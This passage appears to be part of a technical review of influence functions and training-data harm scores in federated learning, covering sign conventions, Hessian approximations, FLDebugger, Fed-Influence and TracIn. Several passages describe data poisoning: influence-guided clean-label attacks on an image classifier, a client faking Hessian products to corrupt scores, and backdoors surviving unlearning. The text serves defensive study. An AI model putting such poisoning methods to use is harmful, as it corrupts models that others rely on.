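The choice of validation data matters much more. If the trusted number were 6, the 6 would score −16 and each 1 would score +4, so a filter would remove the 1s. It could likewise remove good records from a hospital whose patients differ from those in the validation set.

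### Papers use opposite signs

Papers differ on whether a positive score means harm or help, so using a score from one with a removal rule from another may delete the most useful examples. Koh and Liang use the sign given above, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, state that a positive value means harm. Many others measure the effect of removing an example instead of adding weight to it, which reverses the sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus sign, so its positive scores mark helpful examples, as do those in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020).

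Even the formula doesn't always show whether a positive score means an example is helpful or harmful. Wang and colleagues leave out the minus sign too, but they apply it to different measurements. For regression they measure error, so a positive score means that removing the example would increase the error, and the example is helpful. For classification they measure the margin by which the model favours the correct class, so a positive score means that removing the example would increase the margin, and the example is harmful. Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings (2022), in *A Practical Influence Approximation for Privacy-Preserving Data Filtering in Federated Learning*, describe positive influence as good, but the approximation they quote from Koh and Liang has the opposite sign.

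Throughout, the harm score $h(z)$ is positive for harmful examples. You can quickly check whether any software uses the same sign convention by running it on the five numbers above and seeing whether the 6 gets a positive score.

### From robust statistics to spam filters

Statisticians studied the effect of single observations long before large neural networks existed. Frank Hampel's 1974 article on the "influence curve" belongs to robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot distort much. An observation's influence on the mean is its distance from the mean, which has no upper limit, so the 6 has an influence of 6 − 2 = 4. R. Dennis Cook proposed leaving out one observation at a time in 1977, and Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed influence measures for regression in 1980 and 1982. Their datasets were tiny by modern standards. Koh and Liang mention one from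 the 1980 paper with 24 observations and 10 parameters, for which exact calculation was easy.

Koh and Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning. They first checked the method against leave-one-out retraining, using logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest scores, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the changes measured by retraining.

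Koh and Liang also tested whether influence could help a person find wrong labels. They flipped the spam label on a random 10% of 4,147 training emails and trained a logistic regression on the result. They then simulated a reviewer who checks only some of the emails and corrects any flipped labels. A reviewer who started with the most influential emails repaired the dataset sooner than one who started with the emails with the highest training losses or who picked at random. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flipped labels.

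This experiment is often taken as support for harm scores, but it used a different quantity, self-influence. Koh and Liang had no access to test data in this experiment, so they replaced the validation gradient with the example's own gradient:

$$-\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The size of this number shows how much the model's loss on an email would rise if that email were missing from the training data. In the five-number example, it is 16 for the 6 and 1 for each 1. A mislabelled email has high self-influence because the other emails contradict its label, so the model can learn that label only from the email itself. A correctly labelled but very unusual email can have high self-influence for the same reason. Self-influence therefore finds odd examples, and a person has to decide which of them are mislabelled.

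Zhu and Cangelosi found the same mixture when they ranked the original MNIST digits by self-influence. They judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including 3s that look more like 8s. Such a list is better suited to human review than to automatic deletion, since an ambiguous digit may still be correctly labelled.

Another of Koh and Liang's experiments is closer to harm scoring. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, using 20,000 records from more than 100 American hospitals. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then made many mistakes on children. They picked one child whose outcome the model predicted wrongly and scored every training record by its influence on that prediction. The four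 children's records were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next record. The records of the three who had returned were harmful, and the fourth was helpful. Looking at the model's parameters would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child.

All four of those records were correct, but three were harmful because of what was missing from the data. Deleting those three would have left the model with a single child to learn from. A high harm score shows where a problem is, but the remedy may be to collect more data.

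Attackers can use the same mathematics. Koh and Liang used it for clean-label poisoning, calculating how to change the pixels of a training image to raise the loss on a chosen test image as much as possible. Their model, trained on 1,800 images, classified images as dogs or fish. They ran a separate attack for each of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Invisibly changing one training image flipped the model's answer on 57% of them, and changing ten flipped all but one. They trained only the top layer of the network and kept the rest fixed, which makes the model much easier to analyse than one in which every layer learns.

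### What the derivation assumes

The derivation begins by setting the slope of the training loss to zero, so training must have reached a minimum. The loss must have two derivatives because the derivation uses the Hessian. The training loss must also be strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which Koh and Liang assume so that the Hessian has an inverse.

The mean of five numbers and logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters meet all these conditions. Neural networks usually don't, partly because developers often stop training early to save money and to keep the model from memorising its data. The loss may also be flat in some directions, so that the Hessian has no inverse, and may curve downwards in others. Many networks also use functions with sharp corners, where the derivatives do not exist.

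Koh and Liang tested some of these cases. They trained a small image network with 2,616 parameters for 500,000 steps, and it had not converged. The predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. But they retrained from the existing parameters, not from scratch, and this favours the approximation because it keeps the new model close to the old one. For a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, the formula greatly overestimated the changes. When they smoothed the corner slightly in the influence calculation, the correlation rose to 0.95.

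The usual fix is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is derived by assuming that the network's outputs are linear in the parameters, and so has no negative curvature. The damping term $\lambda I$ adds a small positive $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so $G + \lambda I$ is always invertible.

Damping shrinks the contribution of low-curvature directions to the score much more than that of high-curvature ones. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Without damping, the inverse multiplies a gradient by 0.1 in the first direction and by 100 in the second. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the multipliers become 0.099 and 9.1, so the first direction loses about 1% of its effect and the second loses more than 90%. If a poisoned example acts mainly through low-curvature directions, heavy damping will hide it.

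*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that the repaired formula approximates an adjustment to the existing model rather than retraining from scratch. The adjustment changes how well the model fits $z$ while penalising changes to its other predictions and to its parameters. It is meaningful even for a global model halfway through its training rounds, which is far from a minimum. But a model adjusted for the removal of an example may differ from one that never saw it, which could lead to wrong flags.

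### Avoiding the inverse

With $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, building the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, because each example contributes a $p \times p$ matrix. Inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. A network with a million parameters is small today, but its Hessian has a trillion entries, which would take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take around $10^{18}$ operations.

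Fortunately, the harm score never needs the inverse by itself. It needs only the inverse multiplied by one vector, the validation gradient. If $s = H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{val}}$, then

$$h(z_i) = -s^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

for every training example. The expensive calculation happens once for the whole validation set, and each example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

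To find $s$, one solves the equation $Hs = \nabla L_{\text{val}}$ using Hessian-vector products. The product $Hv$ describes how the training gradient changes when the parameters move a little in the direction $v$. A method that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes it exactly, in about the same time as an ordinary gradient and without ever storing $H$. Koh and Liang tried two ways of using such products. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large systems of equations, goes through all the training data at every step. LiSSA, which they found much faster, uses only a small random sample each time. Writing $v$ for the validation gradient, it starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

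$$r_j = v + (I - \tilde H)\,r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde H$ is the Hessian on the sample, scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1.

With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $v = 1$, the correct answer is 1/0.5 = 2. LiSSA gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and quickly approaches 2. If the curvature is 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but LiSSA has reached only about 64 after 100 steps. Real networks have many directions with such low curvature, so the method often needs thousands of steps. Stopping early has much the same effect as extra damping.

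### EK-FAC

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix that a computer can invert directly. Its predecessor K-FAC and EK-FAC itself were both inventions for speeding up training, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) traces their later move into influence functions. EK-FAC builds its approximation in stages:

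1. It uses the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian.
2. It treats each layer of the network separately and ignores interactions between layers, so that it can invert one block at a time.
3. Within a layer, it estimates two small matrices. $A$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The curvature linking two weights is then roughly an entry of $A$ times an entry of $S$. K-FAC stops here.
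4. EK-FAC keeps the main directions of curvature that $A$ and $S$ imply, but measures the curvature along each one from the data.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has a trillion entries. $A$ and $S$ have only a million entries each, and inverting both takes a few billion operations instead of the $10^{18}$ needed to invert the full block.

The third stage assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. This assumption fails if, for instance, the inputs that activate a layer most strongly are also the ones on which the model makes its worst errors. The fourth stage corrects the amount of curvature along each direction but not the directions themselves, so some of the approximation error remains.

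EK-FAC computes the gradients in $S$ using labels sampled from the model's predictions instead of the recorded labels. A flipped label can therefore distort the curvature only by changing the trained model.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application they knew of was to an image model with 300 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster at the inverse step. But they measured accuracy against the adjusted-model question rather than against retraining, and they included only some of each model's layers.

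### Current practice

Recent work mostly evaluates influence scores using the linear datamodelling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, often half of it each time, and record each model's output on a test example. They also add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs, so 1 means the sums put the subsets in the right order and 0 means they do no better than a random order. This tests predictions about the combined effect of thousands of examples, which is easier to predict than the effect of one.

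In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) asked whether a more accurate Hessian gives better scores. It might not have, because neural networks stray far from the assumptions behind influence functions. They used networks small enough to invert the full matrix, trained them on 1,617 tiny images of digits, and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. Better approximations generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did better than EK-FAC, which did better than K-FAC.

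Switching from the exact Hessian to the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the total loss in score quality between the exact Hessian and K-FAC after ten passes over the data, but only 5% after 1,000 passes. K-FAC and EK-FAC both make this switch, so if the result carries over to larger networks, their scores deserve less trust in the early rounds of federated learning.

Wang and colleagues combine EK-FAC with an iterative method in an algorithm they call ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer for $s$ and repeatedly corrects it:

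$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\left[(G+\lambda I)\,s_k - \nabla L_{\text{val}}\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the remaining error, $P$ is EK-FAC's version of the curvature, $\tilde\lambda$ is its damping and $\alpha$ is a step size. Because $P$ already accounts for most of the difference between steep and flat directions, ASTRA usually settles in fewer than 200 steps. It reached a linear datamodelling score of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged the scores from several separately trained models. The gain was largest for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, where ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional networks. Experiments on federated poisoning often use these networks, so EK-FAC may be a poor default for them.

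Most work in 2026 concerns language models. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on a full set of texts and one on the same texts without any sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For test sentences that only the full model got right, they checked whether each method's ten top-ranked training sentences were among those removed. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions. Up to 86% of its top sentences contained the right construction in the easiest case, but at most 30% did for words such as "himself", where a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, no method got above 35%. Many of the other top sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself".

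They rescale the gradients to the same length so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate the ranking. This may be a poor choice for finding poisoned data, because it removes differences in gradient size. With the five numbers, the 6 would score +1 and each 1 would score −1. The scores would keep their signs, but they would no longer show the larger gradient that makes the 6 stand out.

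*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checks its influence scores by training 270 small language models with different groups of sentences removed. It cautions that scores can pass this check without predicting how large the effect of removal will be. This is a problem for a filter that deletes every example above a fixed score, but not for one that only ranks examples.

With EK-FAC or ASTRA, computing the training gradients also becomes a large part of the computation, alongside the inverse. Ranking a whole dataset takes a gradient for every training example, which is roughly another pass over all the data. In federated learning, each client can compute the gradients of its own examples. Finding $s$ is harder to divide, because the Hessian is an average over all the clients' examples, and no single party holds them all.

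## How can these scores be computed when the data stay with the clients?

The hard part of a harm score is the vector $s = H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{val}}$, because the Hessian depends on every client's data. But the Hessian is an average, so the clients can share the work. If $H_k$ is the Hessian on client $k$'s $n_k$ examples, then for any vector $v$

$$Hv = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,H_k v$$

Each client can therefore compute its own part of a Hessian-vector product, and the server can average the parts just as it averages updates.

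### Sending vectors instead of data

LiSSA, which finds $s$ through repeated Hessian-vector products, then works like this:

1. The server computes the validation gradient $v$ at the current global model and uses it as the first estimate, $r_0$. If the clients hold the validation examples, each computes a gradient on its own share and the server averages them.
2. The server sends the latest estimate, $r_{j-1}$, to the clients.
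3. Client $k$ computes $H_k r_{j-1}$ on its own data and sends back the result.
4. The server averages the results to get $Hr_{j-1}$ and sets $r_j = v + r_{j-1} - Hr_{j-1}$. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the estimate settles.
5. The server sends the final vector, $s$, to every client. Each client takes its dot product with the gradient of each of its examples and reverses the sign to get the harm scores.

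In the five-number example, where client A holds {1, 1} and client B holds {1, 1, 6}, this gives $s = 1$ and the same scores as before, −1 for each 1 and +4 for the 6.

According to *LIA* (2022), which proposes a score that needs fewer resources, Koh and Liang's method would require sending all the training or test data across the network in every round. The exchange above avoids this because every message is a list of $p$ numbers, the same length as an ordinary update. The server needs only the sum of the clients' products, so secure aggregation could hide each client's product.

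The number of messages is a bigger problem. Each repetition multiplies the error by about $1 - 1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the highest curvature divided by the lowest. If curvatures range from 0.01 to 1, $\kappa$ is 100, and cutting the error to 1% takes about 460 repetitions. With a million parameters at four bytes each, a client that takes part in every repetition receives about 1.8 gigabytes and sends the same amount. Damping of 0.1 reduces $\kappa$ to 10 and the number of repetitions to about 44, but it also changes the scores.

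Xiao and Ji (2023), in *Communication-Efficient Federated Hypergradient Computation via Aggregated Iterative Differentiation*, reduce communication by adding the Hessian-vector products to training rounds that are needed anyway. With ten training steps and ten repetitions, this cuts the communication rounds from 33 to 23. The drawback is that the clients compute the products while the model is still changing. Xiao and Ji wanted the vector $s$ to tune a model's settings, which requires the same product of the inverse Hessian and the validation gradient.

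### Why a client's own Hessian is not enough

A client could avoid all these messages by computing $s$ from its own Hessian, but the result would generally be wrong because $s$ depends on the inverse of the average Hessian across clients. For example, if two clients of equal size have curvatures of 0.2 and 1, the average curvature is 0.6 and its inverse is about 1.7. The clients on their own would use inverses of 5 and 1, and averaging these gives 3, which is still wrong.

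*FedNest* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared local Hessians with a shared Hessian on handwritten digits, again for tuning a model. Local Hessians worked well when the clients' data were IID. On non-IID data they gave a significantly worse model than the shared Hessian, which did as well as it had on IID data. The test measured the tuned model's accuracy, not harm scores, and the Hessian covered only the last layer's 2,010 parameters. Still, a hospital with unusual patients can't rely on its own Hessian to give the right scores.

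### Adding up scores by client

In *Efficient Federated-Learning Model Debugging* (2021), Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced FLDebugger, which they describe as the first debugging framework for federated learning. FLDebugger traces the global model's test errors to the clients most responsible, and then to those clients' examples. They extended it in *Privacy-Preserving Efficient Federated-Learning Model Debugging* (2022).

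The computation relies on influence scores being additive, so a client's total is the sum of the scores of its data points. In the five-number example, client B's total is 4 − 1 − 1 = +2 and client A's is −2. Client B is the one to investigate, although only one of its three numbers is bad.

The totals are less accurate than the individual scores because the formula assumes a small change in the data, and removing a client may remove a large part of the data. The predicted change in validation loss is −0.4 for removing client B and +0.4 for removing client A, while the true changes are −0.5 and +0.89.

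Bad and good examples can also cancel out within a client's total. If both clients held {1, 1, 6}, both totals would be zero, and the client screen would flag neither. Checking clients first works when a few of them hold most of the bad data, but it can miss careless labelling that is equally common at every client.

### FLDebugger's two ways of finding $s$

FLDebugger offers two approximations to the inverse-Hessian product. Li (2022), in slides also titled *Efficient Federated-Learning Model Debugging*, calls them computation-efficient and communication-saving.

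The computation-efficient method is the LiSSA exchange described above, with damping. Clients use small batches of their data to reduce the cost.

The communication-saving method treats $Hx = v$ as a list of $p$ separate equations, one for each row of the Hessian. At each step the server picks one client at random, which estimates a row $h_l$ from a batch of its data. The current answer then moves just far enough to satisfy that equation:

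$$x_j = x_{j-1} + \frac{v_l - h_l \cdot x_{j-1}}{\lVert h_l \rVert^2}\,h_l$$

This is called the randomised Kaczmarz method. Suppose the equations are $2a + b = 3$ and $a + 2b = 3$, whose solution is (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), the first equation moves the answer to (1.2, 0.6) and the second moves it to (1.32, 0.84). Another pass through both equations moves it to about (1.20, 0.90), and further passes bring it closer to (1, 1).

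Only one client has to respond at each step, which reduces communication. But non-IID clients have different Hessians, so their equations contradict one another, and the answer may never converge exactly. The stated total communication is on the order of $Kp$ for $K$ clients. If each step sends one vector of length $p$, that allows roughly $K$ steps, far fewer than the $p$ equations of a large model, so the result can only be approximate.

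The table gives the resource requirements from Li's slides, where $r$ is the number of repetitions. The measured figures are for finding bad clients by adding up their examples' scores, except those in the last row, which are for a shortcut that uses no scores.

| Method | Computation | Communication | Measured time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and invert the full Hessian | $np^2 + p^3$ | $Kp^2$ | – | – |
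| Computation-efficient | $np$ | $rp$ | 1,116 s | 209.3 MB |
| Communication-saving | $np$ | $Kp$ | 1,308 s | 89.7 MB |
| Training log | Distances only | None | 0.1 s | 0 MB |

### The training-log shortcut

The shortcut is not an influence function. The server already has a log of the models that clients sent during training, and it measures how far each one was from the global model. For client $k$, the average distance over the second half of training is

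$$D_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{t=T/2}^{T} a_t^k\,\lVert w_t^k - w_t \rVert$$

where $a_t^k$ is 1 if the client took part in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $N_k$ is the number of those rounds. The server flags a client if its distance divided by the median distance exceeds a threshold.

If nine clients in the running example hold {1, 1} and client B holds {1, 1, 6}, the global estimate settles at 1.24. Local training moves client B's estimate by 1.43, to 2.67, and each of the others by 0.24, to 1, so client B's ratio is 6. With only clients A and B, the global estimate settles at 2, and local training moves client A's estimate by 1 and client B's by 0.67. The clean client now looks more suspicious because client B has more data and pulls the average towards its own estimate.

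The shortcut uses no validation data, so, like Krum and the other rules that compare updates, it cannot tell a harmful client from an unusual one. It also requires the server to have access to each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents.

Once the server has a list of suspicious clients, only those clients need to score their examples. This saves many gradient calculations, but the work of finding $s$ remains, because the Hessian still covers every client's data.

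### How well does FLDebugger work?

Li and colleagues tested FLDebugger on 50 real devices (20 edge computers, 20 laptops and 10 desktops) and in larger simulations. The log shortcut found the bad clients with 100% precision and recall at a threshold of 1.5. It was more than 10,000 times as fast as adding up influence scores, so it is the more practical first step when most clients are clean and fairly similar.

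The influence scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the changes in loss that the researchers measured by removing data and retraining. This accounts for only about 36% of the variation, so the scores are better for choosing which data to inspect than for predicting the effect of deleting them.

Li reports around 90% accuracy in identifying bad clients and examples. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the bad data were. If a tenth of the examples were bad, a filter that flagged nothing would also be 90% accurate.

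The rule for examples flags any whose score is much larger than the median. Li justifies this by arguing that bad examples have larger absolute scores than good ones when most of the data are good. But rare, useful examples can have large scores too. When the trusted number is 6, for instance, the 6 still has by far the largest absolute score, so a rule based on size alone would delete the most helpful number in the dataset. Keeping the sign and flagging only large positive harm scores avoids this mistake if the validation set represents the rare cases.

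FLDebugger also makes the server pick clients for retraining with probability proportional to their number of examples times their distance from the global model. This favours clients from which the model can still learn. However, the log screen also uses distance to identify bad clients, so a bad client just below the threshold would take part more often than before. Li and colleagues report that retraining significantly improved the model, but their slides don't include a figure for the improvement.

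All of this assumes that participants are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the procedure even if they are curious about one another's data. A poisoner can hide its own examples' scores, and it can also corrupt everyone else's by sending a false Hessian-vector product. In the five-number example, client B has three fifths of the weight. If it reported a curvature of −4 instead of 1, the average would be −2, and solving for $s$ would give −0.5 instead of 1. The 6 would then score −2 and every 1 would score +0.5, so honest clients would delete their good data. A server could reject a negative curvature, since the Gauss–Newton matrix never has one, but a false positive-valued curvature would be harder to detect.

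### Fed-Influence

Xue and colleagues developed the other early method, Fed-Influence, which measures the influence of whole clients. It estimates how the global model's parameters would differ if client $c$ had never taken part. The server can test the estimated model on any measure, such as loss or accuracy. Fed-Influence needs no inverse Hessian because it follows the training process round by round instead of assuming that training has reached a minimum.

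Let $\epsilon_t$ be the estimated difference after round $t$, starting from zero. Then

$$\epsilon_t = M_t\,\epsilon_{t-1} + \left(w_t^{-c} - w_t\right)$$

The term in brackets is the immediate effect. The server recalculates this round's average without client $c$, giving $w_t^{-c}$, and subtracts the actual average. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier rounds, in which client $c$ changed the model that the others started from. $M_t$ is a weighted average, over the other clients, of the product of the $(I - \eta H)$ factors from each client's local steps.

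Suppose clients A and B start at 1 and take one step per round with a step size of 0.5.

- In round 1 the global estimate moves to 1.5. Without client B it would have stayed at 1, so $\epsilon_1 = -0.5$.
- In round 2 the estimate moves to 1.75, while client A's own model is at 1.25. The immediate effect is −0.5. The earlier effect shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, to −0.25, so $\epsilon_2 = -0.75$.

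Subtracting 0.75 from 1.75 gives 1, the value that training without client B would have reached. The estimate is exact here because the curvature is constant.

Errors can build up in other models. Xue and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded if the loss is strongly convex and the step size is small. If the loss is convex but flat in places, the error may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the loss is not convex or the step size is too large, the bound grows exponentially. In a small image network, the estimated influence on one layer began rising sharply around round 125 and was on the order of $10^{11}$ by round 200.

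To fix this, the server treats each layer separately. If the carried-over effect grows in magnitude in a layer, the server drops it for that layer from then on and keeps only the immediate effect. The server doesn't drop it in every layer because, with five of 100 clients in each round, the other 95 would then have an influence of zero.

Xue and colleagues compared the estimated effects on loss with the true effects, measured by retraining, in three settings. The correlation was 0.99 for logistic regression. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, it was 0.80 for a simple network with 50 IID clients and 0.62 for a more realistic one with 100 non-IID clients.

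Xue and colleagues also removed the least valuable clients partway through training. In the realistic FEMNIST setting, removing 5% of the clients at round 1,500 of 2,000 raised accuracy from 76.10% to 76.50%. For logistic regression, removing 30% of them raised it from 53.86% to 55.66%. The gains are small, but nobody had poisoned the data. They tried several fractions, so the gains may be smaller when the server has to choose one in advance.

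Fed-Influence needs more communication than its description as efficient suggests. To approximate the Hessian, each client uploads the gradients of 50 random examples for every local step. The FEMNIST experiments use two local steps per round, so each client uploads 100 gradient vectors per round in addition to its usual update. Gradients of single examples can also reveal much more about a client's data than an averaged gradient does.

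### Later methods

*Lazy But Effective* (2025) notes that influence functions are still not widely used in federated learning, mainly because they require so much computation. More recent methods are designed to reduce this computation or to adapt influence functions to other settings.

The closest successor is *Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which scores individual examples during a single training run. Each client estimates the immediate effect of each of its examples on validation loss. It sends the server these estimates, its update, and a summary of its Hessian: the 20 directions of greatest curvature and the curvature along each. The server then uses the same factor $(I - \eta H)$ as Fed-Influence to carry each example's effect through later rounds. Most of the carried-over effects stopped changing after about 20 rounds.

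Over 100 rounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training with these scores took 985 seconds, compared with 481 for plain training. These times exclude communication, and each of the 20 directions has as many entries as the model has parameters. The summary also discards any effect outside the steepest directions, but training does the least to undo changes where the loss is flat, so the summary can hide some poisoned examples, as heavy damping can.

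Zeng and colleagues tested the scores by using them to give better clients more weight. Accuracy was over 10% higher on average than with competing methods when some examples came from classes outside the task. They did not compare the scores with retraining, so the result supports using the scores to weight clients but gives little evidence about whether they pick out the right examples.

*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) uses influence to remove data from a trained model without retraining. The client that holds the data runs ten conjugate gradient steps and sends the server a correction. This was about 48 times as fast as retraining in the main experiment. But when one of ten clients had planted a backdoor, the correction reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 84.35% to 71.37%, while retraining reduced it to 9.64%.

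Several features of the method could explain the weak result. It uses the client's own Hessian instead of the shared one, and it caps the size of the correction. The published formula also has the wrong sign for removing data, and as written would give the data more weight.

The log screen and Fed-Influence both need individual updates. *FedAttr* (2026), which is for federations that train language models, instead estimates one client's update from secure sums over groups of clients. The server averages the sums for several groups that include the client, does the same for groups that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first. If every other client appears equally often in both kinds of group, the others cancel out and the server recovers the client's update exactly, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Otherwise, some of the others' updates remain as noise, which makes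 attribution less accurate but preserves more privacy.

Some organisations hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank that knows customers' deposits and a lender that knows their incomes. No party can then compute an example's gradient alone. *Enabling SQL-based Training Data Debugging for Federated Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) handles this case for two parties and logistic regression. Its first method computes the Hessian-vector products on encrypted data, but encryption and repeated messages make it too slow for large datasets. Its second method lets each party train its own part of the model and combines the parts securely, which is faster and more accurate.

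## Can scores collected during training replace the Hessian?

Most of the computation and messages in the methods above go into the Hessian. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, developed at Google, avoids it by following the validation loss during training. When gradient descent takes a small step on one example $z$, the validation loss changes by about

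$$L_{\text{val}}(w_{t+1}) - L_{\text{val}}(w_t) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(w_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;w_t)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the validation loss, so $z$ is helpful. If they point in opposite directions, $z$ is harmful. Adding up the changes in validation loss over every step that used $z$ gives its total effect.

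Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version of TracIn uses $k$ models saved during training, known as checkpoints:

$$h_{\text{TracIn}}(z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(w_{t_i})\cdot\nabla\ell(z;w_{t_i})$$

The published formula has no minus sign, so positive scores mark helpful examples. Adding a minus sign makes positive scores mark harmful examples, as they do for the harm score.

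The derivation assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, calls this assumption unrealistic. For a batch of $b$ examples, TracIn assigns each example the change in loss that its $1/b$ share of the step would cause. On handwritten digits, these estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes in loss.

TracIn needs no matrix inverse and doesn't require training to reach a minimum. It also suits federated learning, because the server already has a global model from every round. For each checkpoint, the server can send out the model and its validation gradient, and each client can compute the dot products for its own examples. Ten checkpoints take ten exchanges, while LiSSA needed about 460 in the earlier example.

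### Choosing the checkpoints

Take the five numbers {1, 1, 1, 1, 6} again, with 1 as the trusted number. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and each step moves it halfway to the mean, so that it goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5 and finally settles at 2. With checkpoints at 0, 1 and 2, and leaving out the constant step size, the scores are:

| Checkpoint | Validation gradient | Score of the 6 | Score of each 1 |
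|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −6 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | +4 | −1 |
| Total | | −2 | −2 |

The 6 does help at first, because it pulls the estimate up from 0 towards 1. But the totals no longer separate it from the good numbers. Without the first checkpoint, the scores are +4 and −1, the same as the harm scores.

Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. They advise against checkpoints from the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, and from after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. Using several checkpoints also helps. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the checkpoint after 30 passes over the data, and more mislabelled trucks with the one after 150 passes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that relying on a few selected checkpoints may make the estimates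 less accurate.

In that experiment, Garima and colleagues relabeled 10% of the training images, giving each the incorrect label that a network trained on clean data scored highest. They ranked all the images by self-influence, computed from the last layer only. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for an influence function. A reviewer who checked those 10,000 images from TracIn's ranking would find over 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels, so just over 40% of the images checked would be mislabeled.

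TracIn's advantage may come partly from also using models from earlier in training, some of which had probably not yet memorised the wrong labels. The final network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so it had memorised nearly all the wrong ones, and a memorised label has a very small gradient. But as with Koh and Liang's spam emails, self-influence finds odd examples, which are not necessarily harmful. Results on images also may not carry over to text. *UTrace* (2024), a paper on tracing poisoned data in jointly trained models, found that its inner-product heuristic failed to select the relevant poisoned samples in text.

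### What happens after the step

TracIn counts the effect of each step as if it were permanent, but later training may undo it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use a formula that follows the effect to the end of training. Using $z$ at step $s$ changes the final validation loss by about

$$-\eta_s\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(w_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla\ell(z;w_s)$$

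where $H_k$ is the Hessian on the batch at step $k$. These are the same factors that Fed-Influence uses to carry a client's effect from round to round. TracIn in effect replaces the product with 1, and it uses the validation gradient at the time of the step.

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an example contributes a gradient of size 1 in both directions at each of 100 steps, with a step size of 0.05. Later steps quickly undo the example's effect in the steep direction, so the total effect there is only 0.1. In the flat direction it is 4.9. TracIn gives a total of 5 in both, which is about right for the flat direction but 50 times too large for the steep one. With unlimited training, the true totals would approach 0.1 and 100. These are the inverses of the curvatures, which is why the influence function contains $H^{-1}$.

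TracIn can overrate examples whose effects the rest of the data would soon correct. This can be useful when an attacker submits, say, 20 copies of a bad example. Removing one copy changes little because the other 19 remain, but TracIn still counts each copy's effect during training.

Wang and colleagues tested the longer formula on a small network trained on MNIST, using an approximation of the Hessian that takes less compute. They removed single examples and retrained with everything else unchanged, including the order of the batches. Their scores had a high rank correlation with the true effects, while an influence function's correlation was very weak. In a language model, they found that examples mattered most in a brief period at the start of training and again towards the end. An early example lost the most influence when similar examples followed it.

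That fits Tolpegin and colleagues' finding that the model recovered soon after the label-flipping clients left, since honest clients kept supplying similar images with correct labels. The effect of a backdoor image may last longer.

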